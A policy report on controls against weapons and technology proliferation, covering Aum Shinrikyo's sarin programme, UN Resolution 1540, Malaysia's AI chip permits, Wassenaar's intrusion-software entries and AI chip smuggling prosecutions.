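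By the spring of 1994, the authorities knew of an unsolved disappearance, a fraudulent land deal, a bad smell and two fines in Australia. None of these pointed clearly to chemical weapons, and they were spread across several police forces and two countries, so only an unusually alert official would have connected them.

This excuse is much weaker after 27 June 1994. That night the group released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a case against it. Eight people died and about 200 were injured. The local police focused on a resident who had weedkiller in his house. In July people living near the Kamikuishiki compound reported a strange smell, but the group refused to let the police in and the police did not pursue the matter. After another leak in November, police tested the soil outside the compound and found a chemical that showed sarin had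 been made there. Newspapers reported the finding on 1 January 1995. That month Kyle Olson, an American analyst, suggested that Matsumoto had been a rehearsal and that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

The police still could not prosecute anyone for making the gas. They had to link members to a specific murder, assault or kidnapping, and eventually a fingerprint tied one member to a kidnapping. They planned to search the group's premises on 22 March, but the leaders found out and attacked the subway on 20 March. Naofumi Miyasaki of Japan's National Defense Academy told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that the government had overlooked the group's weapons capabilities for more than five years. American agencies had missed the group too, and a senior law enforcement official told the Senate investigators that "they weren't on our radar screen".

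Even this slow and hesitant policing hindered the group more than any control on what it bought. The newspaper reports in January frightened the leaders into destroying their stock of sarin, so the batch they used in the subway was made in a hurry and impure. Danzig and colleagues believe that many more people could have died otherwise.

### An export list and a domestic buyer

Japan was a founding member of the Australia Group, which formed after Iraq made chemical weapons with materials from Western companies. By 1993 the group's lists covered more than 50 precursor chemicals, and a Japanese company needed a licence to export any of them to Iraq or Libya.

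A company that needed a licence to export the chemical from Japan could deliver it to Hasegawa Chemical without one, because the chemical never left the country. A catch-all control would not have helped either, since it too applies only to exports. No member of the Australia Group had broken the group's rules or applied them carelessly, but those rules did not cover domestic sales.

Export lists are most useful against a buyer whose own country cannot make what he needs. Libya could not make centrifuge parts and had to order them from abroad, which at least gave other governments a chance to refuse a licence. Aum was buying in Japan, one of the world's largest chemical markets. To stop it, Japan would have needed controls on domestic sale and possession, such as permits to hold certain chemicals, checks on new customers, a duty to report suspicious orders, and inspections. These burden far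 more people than export controls do, because most customers for the chemicals are ordinary manufacturers. This helps explain why governments have been more willing to control exports.

The Australia Group later took terrorists into account. In 2002, for example, its members lowered the threshold for export controls on fermenters, the vessels used for growing microbes, from 100 litres to 20. But Aum built its own fermenters, and a group that bought one from a domestic dealer would still not need an export licence.

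### Was it skill or supply?

Danzig and colleagues conclude that the group had plenty of money and little trouble getting information and materials, but lacked practical skill. Its organisation made this worse. The leaders kept the weapons work to a small circle for secrecy, so they could not advertise for specialists. Instead, they chose the trusted member whose background seemed closest to the job. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had trained in virology but was put to work on bacteria. Tsuchiya was more capable, but he ranked below the people he worked with and had to defer to them when they preferred a worse method.

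The factory is the best evidence for this view, because the group found equipment easier to buy than the expertise to run it. It had the building, the equipment and the chemicals, but could not get the plant to work. Nakagawa blamed the plant's managers, who tried to copy a laboratory process at industrial scale without knowing how. One of the group's leaders, Fumihiro Joyu, tried to recruit an experienced Russian chemical engineer to fix it, but failed.

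The biological programme fits less well. In Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig stressed the lack of skill here too, saying that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The same gap between reading and doing comes up in the dispute over what a small group could do with a downloaded AI model. But Endo also had the wrong bacteria. According to Nakagawa, the group considered ordering anthrax from an American culture collection, a laboratory that keeps and supplies microbes, but decided against it because the order might be traced. Endo tried and failed to steal some from a research institute. He finally got a strain through a sympathiser, probably at a university, but it was a harmless one used in animal vaccines. Danzig and colleagues accept that dangerous strains were much harder to get than chemicals.

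Supply therefore limited the group's biological programme, and the existence of records at a culture collection was enough to deter the group. The same leaders paid for the biological and chemical programmes, but the chemical programme had both a better scientist and easier purchases. One case is not enough to separate the effects of skill and supply.

Skill and supply were also linked. The group tried to buy a powerful sprayer from a European company, learned that it would take two months, and built its own, which broke down repeatedly. The delay in supply exposed what looks like incompetence. The study attributes the group's habit of building its own equipment partly to ideology and thrift, and partly to fear of discovery. If fear was important, the risk of being noticed while shopping hindered the group considerably, even though few sellers turned it away.

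The evidence also has weaknesses. Many of the informants were prisoners on death row, interviewed in sessions of an hour or less that the researchers could not record. Endo declined to talk. The team stated in the first edition that the factory had produced a small amount of sarin, but withdrew this in the second. Further interviews with the central figures are impossible. Japan hanged Asahara and six other members in July 2018, as The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018) reported, and Nakagawa, Tsuchiya and Endo were among them.

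NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the group a key data point because there are so few cases, which is also a reason not to rely on it too heavily. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that several senior public figures wrongly predicted a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. The absence of such an attack is consistent with Danzig's view that the work is difficult, but it could also mean that few groups try or that the police catch them earlier. Danzig and colleagues warn against taking comfort from Aum's failures, because the group kept trying and learned from some of them. Nakagawa thought it would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

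The case supports only the narrower conclusion that a rich group in Japan in 1993 found chemicals easy to buy and expertise hard to find. The group faced hardly any obstacles to buying chemicals, so its experience is poor evidence that obstacles would have made no difference.

### A crime to make it

In April 1995, within weeks of the subway attack, Japan made it a crime to produce, import, possess or release sarin and similar substances. Another law, passed at about the same time, banned chemical weapons in general and regulated the chemicals used to make them, which allowed Japan to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. In October a court ordered Aum dissolved as a religious corporation, and parliament then gave officials more power to question religious bodies about their finances and activities. A 1999 law put the group's successors under surveillance. Japan did not begin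 to regulate the possession of dangerous pathogens in general until 2007.

The Convention, which came into force in 1997, addresses the gap that Aum had used. Article VII requires each member state to prohibit people and companies on its territory, and its citizens abroad, from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and to back this with criminal penalties. Under Article VI, governments must make sure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are produced, acquired and used only for permitted purposes, whether or not they cross a border. Companies report certain activities involving listed chemicals above set quantities, and international inspectors can visit the plants.

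Inspectors would probably not have found Satyan 7, since Aum would hardly have declared it. A criminal ban on production would have mattered more, because the soil samples of November 1994 would then have been evidence of a crime, and the police would not have had to wait for a fingerprint from a kidnapping. Japan had signed the Convention in January 1993, while Aum was still equipping its laboratories, but had not yet passed the law to carry it out.

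## Resolution 1540: an obligation on every state

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds only the states that join it, and Japan's experience shows that even a signatory may lack the necessary law when it needs one. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member, whatever treaties it has signed, to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors.

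### Why the Council acted

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. They were also learning how much private manufacturers, shippers and brokers had sold to state weapons programmes. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, A.Q. Khan's televised confession in February 2004 heightened this second concern. The resolution was therefore a response to both concerns.

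The existing weapons treaties had different members and provisions, which left gaps. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for intercepting suspicious shipments, but it was voluntary and states could join only by invitation. A new treaty would have taken years and bound only the states that ratified it.

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members when it finds a threat to international peace. Chatham House's legal briefing *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (September 2004) noted that this was quicker than making a treaty. It added that the resolution did not authorise the use of force, and that its success would depend largely on the monitoring committee and the states that supported it.

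The vote on 28 April was unanimous, but the resolution "was not easily adopted", according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Council had held an open debate on it six days earlier, and some states doubted that the Council had the right to make such a rule.

### What the resolution orders

The main duties are in the first three numbered paragraphs of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*.

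Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from doing these things. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing.

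Paragraph 3 requires controls on the weapons and on "related materials", under four headings:

- (a) measures to account for items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- (b) physical protection, such as guards and locks;
- (c) border controls and policing against illicit trafficking and brokering;
- (d) controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport of such trade, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

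Paragraph 3 is broader than the resolution's reputation suggests. It requires controls against proliferation in general and doesn't exempt sales to governments. The Khan network sold to states, but the paragraph would still have covered its Malaysian workshop, Dubai traders and shipments.

The language is softer in the later paragraphs, where the Council mostly "calls upon" states to act instead of using "decides", as it does in the first three. Reaching Critical Will describes national reports as an obligation, but the Council only "calls upon" states to submit them.

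### The two definitions

The resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and applies this test only to activities it covers. Because the authority must be lawful, a government employee who sells secrets without permission can be a non-state actor. A broker who buys for a government's weapons programme with its approval is a harder case. He could claim to act under that government's authority, and someone would have to decide whether the authority was lawful. Exporting states can largely avoid this question because the controls in paragraph 3 apply whoever the customer is.

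Resolution 1540 defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that are "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or included on national control lists" and that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems.

This definition relies on lists that other bodies write. The "arrangements" are in practice the supplier groups, so the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group became a reference point even for countries in neither group. But the resolution does not name the arrangements, and paragraph 6 asks states to develop control lists only "when necessary". The ordinary aluminium that the Malaysian workshop bought was on no supplier list, so it would have met the definition only if a national list had included it. Because the definition is tied to the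 three kinds of weapon, it is also debatable whether it could ever cover AI.

### The committee and its experts

Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all 15 Council members, at first for no more than two years, and the Council has kept renewing it. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports that the latest extension, in November 2022, runs until 30 November 2032. The duties on states, unlike the committee's mandate, have no expiry date.

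States report to the committee on the laws and measures they have adopted. The committee and its experts keep a table for each country, called a matrix, that breaks the resolution into separate measures. According to the 1540 Committee (2025), the entries on export controls include legislation, licensing provisions, the licensing authority and control lists.

The Group of Experts, which the Council formalized in 2011, has little power. The Stimson Center explains that the group has no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted, unlike the bodies that support other Council committees. It also may not tell a state how best to carry out the resolution or which requirements matter most. For example, it could not advise a country with a busy container port and no chemical industry to start with the port. Governments tend to start with whatever they already care about or can most easily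 get help with.

A state that ignores the resolution faces no automatic penalty. In paragraph 11 the Council says it intends to take "further decisions" if required. It could impose sanctions on a particular country in a separate resolution, but any of the five permanent members could veto that resolution.

The committee has also struggled to do its ordinary work. In UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN disarmament office, the British diplomat Laura Navalta says that six revisions of the previous year's work programme failed to win agreement. The 2026 programme passed after a single draft, partly because its drafters avoided areas that could cause disagreement. In March 2026 the Council had still not appointed the year's committee chairs, so the United States, as Council president that month, gave the annual briefing. The expert group had vacancies, and UN staff cuts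 were slowing translation.

In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical guide to help states. The committee announced its first, a voluntary guide on export controls, in October 2025.

States that need help can ask the committee to find a donor. By October 2025, 46 states and 20 organisations were offering assistance, but the committee had received only five requests in the previous year. The need is probably greater than that number suggests, because much of the aid goes through other channels. In *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of the journal *1540 Compass*, Sylvain Paile-Calvo and the US State Department's export control office describe two of the largest programmes. The EU programme had assisted 53 partner countries, and the two programmes together had helped Moldova pass a new trade control law.

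### What the figures count

The latest figures mostly measure participation in the committee's process.

| Measure | Count | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that have submitted at least one report | 185 of 193 | October 2025 | 1540 Committee |
| States with a named point of contact | 157 | March 2026 | UNODA |
| States with a voluntary action plan | 39 | October 2025 | 1540 Committee |
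| Southeast Asian (ASEAN) states with an export control law | 6 of 11 | March 2026 | UNODA |

Only the last row counts laws, and it covers only Southeast Asia, an important region for the chip trade. Almost half of the governments there had no national export control law more than twenty years after the Council ordered them to establish export controls. The committee has begun updating every country's matrix for a comprehensive review due before December 2027, which should give a fuller comparison.

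The other rows have caveats. Liberia has submitted a report, but none since 2013. The United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a press summary of a 2025 briefing, reports that 48 states have action plans, but the committee's chair later counted 48 plans and updates from 39 states. UNODA's newsletter lists the same Montenegrin official as the contact for both Montenegro and Argentina, presumably a copying mistake.

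A filled cell in the matrix is better evidence than a report, because it records a specific law or measure. But it does not prove that customs officers know about the law, that anyone has money to enforce it, or that a court has ever convicted anyone under it. South Africa had a law and a control list when a flow-forming machine for Libya passed through the country. A cell may also be empty because the government has not reported a law it has.

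O'Neil Hamilton, who once coordinated work on the resolution for Caribbean states, argues in *Beyond Performative Non-Proliferation* that compliance has often become "a largely performative exercise". In his experience, more frequent reporting has not necessarily led to matrices that show robust legislation, and higher implementation rates have not necessarily reduced the risk of proliferation.

Defenders of the process can reply that a law has to exist before anyone can enforce it. Even a rarely used ban on making sarin would have helped the Japanese police in November 1994. The Stimson Center adds that writing a report forces ministries of trade, finance, health and foreign affairs to coordinate with each other. These are real benefits, but they don't answer Hamilton's complaint that many countries stop once they have passed laws and filed reports. The committee's published figures can't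 be used to count those countries, because they include so little about inspections, refused licences or prosecutions.

### Who should make the rules, and who pays

India objected in 2004 that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" for the whole world, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" States normally choose whether to accept a treaty, but the Council's 15 members, five of them with vetoes, imposed a permanent duty on all other states.

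The practical reply is that a terrorist or a broker can go to whichever country has the weakest law, so a rule that states could decline would leave the problem unsolved. The resolution also leaves governments considerable freedom, since they legislate under their own national procedures and paragraph 5 protects their rights under the main weapons treaties. The Stimson Center reports that changes to the text stressing cooperation through regional and international organisations were meant to answer the objection.

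This is a good answer to the fear that the Council would dictate the content of national laws, but a weaker one to the question of who gave the Council the right to legislate. A permanent member can also still block any action over its own failures. India nevertheless now actively supports the work, and in February 2026 it ran a training course on the resolution with UNODA for more than 20 officials from nine countries.

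The drawback of this freedom is that nobody agrees on what "appropriate" and "effective" laws are. Model laws have helped, but a government that does very little can still say it has done what is appropriate.

Small states have a more practical grievance. Hamilton describes committed officials with tiny budgets who must also report under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Many leave, taking their expertise with them. Their governments understandably put food, health care and schools first.

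Christina McAllister of the Stimson Center argues in *Domestic Controls* that security and development need not compete for the same money. Better management of dangerous chemicals, for instance, protects public health and keeps poisons from terrorists. Her argument is convincing for chemicals and ports, but much less so for a detailed list of centrifuge parts in a country that neither makes nor ships them.

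The resolution gives all its requirements equal weight on paper, and the experts have no mandate to rank them. It would make more sense to ask more of the states with the greatest risks, such as transshipment hubs, than of a small island with little trade in sensitive goods. UNODA has proposed a project tailored to small island states and was still seeking support for it in June 2026.

### Malaysia's law and AI chips

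Malaysia is a useful test case because it passed a law to close a gap that the Khan affair had exposed, and then had to apply that law to something new. The law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, allows the government to require permits for strategic goods that leave Malaysia or pass through it.

In July 2025 the trade ministry extended these requirements to high-performance AI chips of US origin. The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* explains that every export, transshipment or transit of such chips now needs a Strategic Trade Permit. Exporters must also notify the authorities. Paragraph 3(d) of the resolution requires states to control exports, transshipment and transit, so Malaysia already had the right kind of system.

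However, the resolution did not require Malaysia to do this. Malaysia acted under pressure from Washington, which wanted to stop the chips from reaching China, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), a report on the news site bdnews24. The suspected offenders are brokers and companies serving Chinese customers. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how Malaysia would deal with a group like Aum.

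The permit also covers only chips leaving Malaysia, and a smuggler would not seek one. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* notes that importing AI chips requires no licence and that data centres have not had to identify their end users. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. A company could legally import thousands of chips and rent them to Chinese customers without applying for a Malaysian permit.

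This weakness became a political problem in November 2026, when Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, came under scrutiny over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies the allegations. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. The next day his ministry said it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country.

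Johari's account of the wider problem also shifted. On 12 November he said that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), which cites the state news agency Bernama. Six days later, when Malaysia was already investigating Speedmatrix, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported him as saying that the country had not yet received evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules. He said he would need the shipping manifests before he could act.

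In response, Johari announced on 12 November that data centre operators would be legally required to report their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip used for AI) they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 were operating.

These duties are not yet law. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The trade ministry is still gathering information on operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, points out that operators who only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Most operators also have confidentiality agreements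 with their clients.

Electricity records will be of limited help in detecting missing chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives a rated power of 700 watts for one version of Nvidia's H100 and 1,000 watts for a B200. Seven megawatts could therefore run either 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s, not counting cooling, memory and other equipment, and chips often draw less than their rated power. A large drop in consumption could justify a visit, but only a physical count or tracking of individual chips would show whether any were missing. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect the sites.

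The disclosure duty will cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. If the United States removes a chip from its control list, Malaysian data centres will no longer have to declare it, even if the Malaysian government still wants to know where it is.

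## The Wassenaar Arrangement and intrusion software: a supplier group controls code

Nobody can count the copies of a program the way Malaysian inspectors could count the chips in a data centre. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, nevertheless added hacking tools to its control list. Its members wanted to restrict the sale of spying tools to repressive governments, but the people who fix security flaws rely on much of the same code and knowledge. The group took four years to correct its wording, and the United States did not bring a version into force until March 2022.

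### The 2013 entries

Governments have long used surveillance to find dissidents. *Exporting Surveillance*, by Maurer and Morgus, traces the practice from East Germany's Stasi to Syria's security forces. By 2011, private companies were selling governments the equipment. The French company Amesys had sold Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. In Egypt, protesters who entered state security offices found an offer for FinFisher, a spyware product from the Gamma group, though Gamma said it had not supplied the country.

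Export Law Blog traces the entry on intrusion software to a British proposal. Omanovic (2013) writes in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* that Britain was targeting malware and rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), which governments can use to take over a device and extract its data. A second entry covered equipment for intercepting and analysing internet traffic. The official reason was a possible threat to international and regional security, according to CSCB's *Export Controls Agreed on Electronic Surveillance Tools*. In a statement carried by IFEX, the campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed the entries but thought they left gaps.

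The group defined intrusion software by what it does. The program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools (such as antivirus products) or to defeat protective countermeasures (such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the device). It must also extract data, alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions supplied from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and tools for tracking lost devices.

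Programs that meet this definition were not themselves on the list. The group controlled the platforms and knowledge behind them, to which the United States later gave these codes:

| US code | Controlled item |
|---|---|
| 4A005 | Systems, equipment and components for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software |
| 4D004 | Software for the same purposes |
| 4D001.a | Software for developing or producing these platforms |
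| 4E001.a | Technology for developing, producing or using these platforms |
| 4E001.c | Technology required to develop intrusion software |
| 5A001.j | Internet surveillance systems that perform all of the listed functions |

This indirect approach made sense because listing the spyware itself could have turned a victim who carried an infected phone across a border into an exporter, or an antivirus company that sent a sample to a foreign laboratory. But the platform used to run the spyware normally stays with the customer who paid for it.

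### How a bug report became an export

Security researchers objected most to the last part of the intrusion software control, 4E001.c. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a phone made by a Korean company. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to run her own instructions. A working exploit usually has to defeat a modern phone's countermeasures, and one that does meets both halves of the definition of intrusion software. Her explanation of how it works is technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing it to Seoul is an intangible transfer.

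The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) shared this reading. Its May 2015 proposal, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2015), stated that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, likewise observe that the new control implicitly involved vulnerabilities and exploits, which had previously been unregulated.

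The exemption for published information would have been little help, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. The researcher in Boston would have needed a licence to warn the manufacturer privately, but not to post her exploit on a public website, where any criminal could find it.

### The US proposal of 2015

BIS proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions beyond work for the US government. The proposal also covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weaknesses in their own networks by attacking them. It set a presumption of denial for tools with rootkit or "zero-day" capability. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, so the presumption would have applied to some of the most useful research.

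BIS expected to soften the effect by issuing broad licences to certain kinds of customer. It estimated that an application would take 58 minutes, excluding the wait for a decision, and acknowledged that it did not know how the rule would affect business. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed" export, so two engineers in the same office might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit if one of them was a foreign national.

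The Federal Register page for *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) lists 264 comments, and BIS later put the total at almost 300. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the technology inaccurately. They also objected to the licensing burden on legitimate business and warned that the control on development technology could cripple research.

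BIS could have rewritten its own rule, but the United States had committed to controlling everything on the Wassenaar list. The United States dropped the proposal and went back to the group in 2016 and 2017 to change the list itself.

### The 2017 amendments

In December 2017 the group published three main changes:

- The entries for platforms now referred to "command and control" of intrusion software, which replaced the broader wording about operating or communicating with it.
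- A note excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" from the control on development technology.
- Another note excluded products limited to basic software updates and upgrades.

The change to "command and control" made the entry more precise. An attacker's exploit and a researcher's exploit can be identical, so no technical description can tell them apart. A platform for directing spyware on other people's devices is easier to distinguish, though penetration testers use similar platforms with the owners' permission.

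The research exemption depends on the purpose of an exchange, which the exporter initially judges. This lets a researcher warn a manufacturer quickly, but a broker could also claim the exemption by labelling an exploit sale as disclosure. BIS therefore added its own note to the US version, which allows it to request information about exempted items to check compliance.

SIPRI has suggested that future list entries for sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, include technical parameters for the related software and technology. The later US entry for model weights used a numerical threshold. Such a threshold would not have solved the problem with exploits, because a dangerous exploit can be a few lines long.

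### The US rule and its licence exception

*Information Security Controls* (BIS, Federal Register, 2021) added the amended entries to the US list. It also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send the items to most destinations without applying for a licence.

Under ACE, a US company can sell a penetration-testing platform to a private bank in Saudi Arabia. It needs a licence to sell the same platform to the Saudi interior ministry, because ACE excludes government buyers in Country Group D, with limited exemptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. ACE also excludes private buyers in Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia. There are exemptions for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and certain favoured customers. Nobody can use ACE for exports to Groups E:1 and E:2, the countries under the strictest US restrictions.

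Under the last condition, exporters cannot rely on ACE if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the item against an information system without its owner's permission. This is the main obstacle for a criminal gang in Germany, but a plausible security company could buy the platform for the gang if the seller had no reason to be suspicious.

The rule treats anyone acting on a government's behalf as a government buyer, so it is stricter with brokers for governments. One company complained that it would have to check the affiliations of "bug bounty hunters", freelancers who report flaws for a reward. BIS accepted that some checks would be necessary but kept the provision in its final rule (Federal Register, 2022). Other commenters argued that researchers also share information unrelated to repairing a particular flaw. BIS replied that many of the activities they described were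 not controlled, and promised to clarify this in guidance.

In the final rule, BIS also closed a loophole by adding the same condition on use to a separate licence exception for encryption products. Otherwise, a seller could have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under that exception without meeting the condition. The rule received only 12 comments before it took effect, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 proposal, which suggests that the changes had met most of the objections.

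### What effect the control had

There is little public evidence on licences. In 2020 trade data for the existing codes affected by the rule, BIS counted 980 shipments worth about $39.1 million. Of these, 120, worth about $1.9 million, went to Group D:1 or D:5 countries and would need a licence application. BIS had no trade data for the new codes, including the one for intrusion platforms, so it estimated their shipments from general figures on technology exports. These figures only forecast how many licence applications the rule would require. Without counts of licences granted and refused, outsiders cannot tell how many sales the control has stopped.

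Countries adopted the control very unevenly. New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that South Africa's regulations referred to the 2010 list, so later entries did not apply there until the country changed its law. Israel is not a member, but its law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so the 2013 control applied to Israeli companies immediately, more than eight years before it applied to American ones.

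But a government can still license exports of a listed product. Israel's defence ministry licensed exports by NSO Group, maker of the Pegasus spyware. In November 2021 BIS put NSO on the Entity List, on the grounds that foreign governments had used its tools against journalists, activists and officials. NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies. An exporting government may care more about the diplomatic benefits of such a sale than about the risk to people abroad.

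The record inside the group is mixed too. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export authorisation and withdrew it in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers. Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware, moved much of its business from Cyprus to Greece after Cypriot police began investigating its founder's surveillance van in 2019. The Greek government later acknowledged that it had licensed a sale of Predator to Madagascar. Greece is a Wassenaar member and Cyprus is not, although EU law applies the same list in both. The move therefore fits the view that a company can find a lenient licensing office within the group better than the view that vendors flee the group.

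All of these companies sold to governments. The Hacking Team leak gives some evidence about private groups that want such tools for themselves. In July 2015, while BIS was still collecting comments, hackers published the company's source code and internal files. Within days, criminals were using exploits from the leak in attacks. They needed no broker or export licence, and withdrawing the company's authorisation could not recover the files.

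### Russia and the consensus rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement grew out of COCOM, the Cold War group through which Western states kept technology from the Soviet bloc. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts that the Arrangement's founders also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia joined and so gained a veto over changes to the control list.

That power became far more important after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions, but finds that the export control groups still made incremental updates. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since the invasion. The pandemic had also slowed the group. Its plenary in late 2022 was its first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement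 Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

At the December 2025 plenary, members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed controls on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The statement lists no new controls on AI chips or quantum computers. It also lists no vetoes, so outsiders depend on governments and researchers for accounts of who blocked which proposals.

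US and European officials have considered a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Formal expulsion would presumably need Russia's consent. Russia was still among the 42 members a year later, and the group scheduled its next plenary for December 2026.

### Matching controls outside the group

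Governments that could not add items to the common list began adding them to their national lists. In September 2024 the United States imposed export controls on quantum computers and certain chipmaking equipment, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The exception rewarded allies for copying the US entries, and no other member could veto it.

The European Commission may add an item to the EU control list only if the member states have accepted a commitment to control it under a treaty or one of the supplier groups. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that the member states met this condition in May 2025 by confirming that they had accepted commitments on items outside the groups' consensus decisions. The Commission then put these items in a new "500 series" of EU-only entries, subject to objection by the European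 Parliament or the Council.

The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and the resulting list took effect on 20 November. It keeps the 2025 list's controls on chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000 and adds data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The new entries also restrict what Russia can buy, because EU sanctions prohibit selling it almost anything on the list.

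These thresholds differ slightly from the American ones. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a performance density of 4 exceeds the main US threshold of 4,800 but falls outside both EU tests. A company could design a weaker chip to fit this gap.

Other countries are following. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway, which aligns its list with the EU's, will make a corresponding update. South Korea added advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its control list from 1 September 2026. The law firm Yulchon's *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) attributes the Korean changes to updates adopted by the four supplier groups. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the EU's need to act outside those groups on the same kinds of item.

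Governments can adopt matching controls faster than members can reach consensus, and the controls are probably stricter because only governments that want them adopt them. But they do not cover members that decline to join, and a broker needs only one supplier in such a country. This gap may be tolerable for chips and chipmaking machines, because few countries make the most advanced ones, but it is much more serious for software, because a small company can write an intrusion platform almost anywhere.

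The EU has already relaxed its controls on quantum computing know-how. Its 2026 list still covers quantum computers, but the general technology entry no longer covers the technology for developing, producing or using them. Narrower controls remain on technology for particular components.

China, which is not a Wassenaar member, is drafting its own controls on hacking technology. In October 2026 its government proposed to ban the export of certain AI technologies for generating malicious code and evading detection, if they meet set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The proposal would also require a licence for some AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities, which defenders use as well as attackers. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters must already register exports of the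 technologies on the proposed list, although the government has not settled which technologies and activities the registration requirement covers.

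## Prosecutions of AI chip smuggling networks

Brokers have smuggled advanced AI chips to China, even though chips should be easier to control than hacking tools because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Between November 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors announced at least five cases, with alleged sums from a few million dollars to $2.5 billion. A few defendants have admitted guilt, but most of the allegations have not been tested at trial.

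### A property company in Florida

On 19 November 2025 federal agents arrested four people over exports through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) notes that, despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, who owned the company, allegedly used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips in the United States and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

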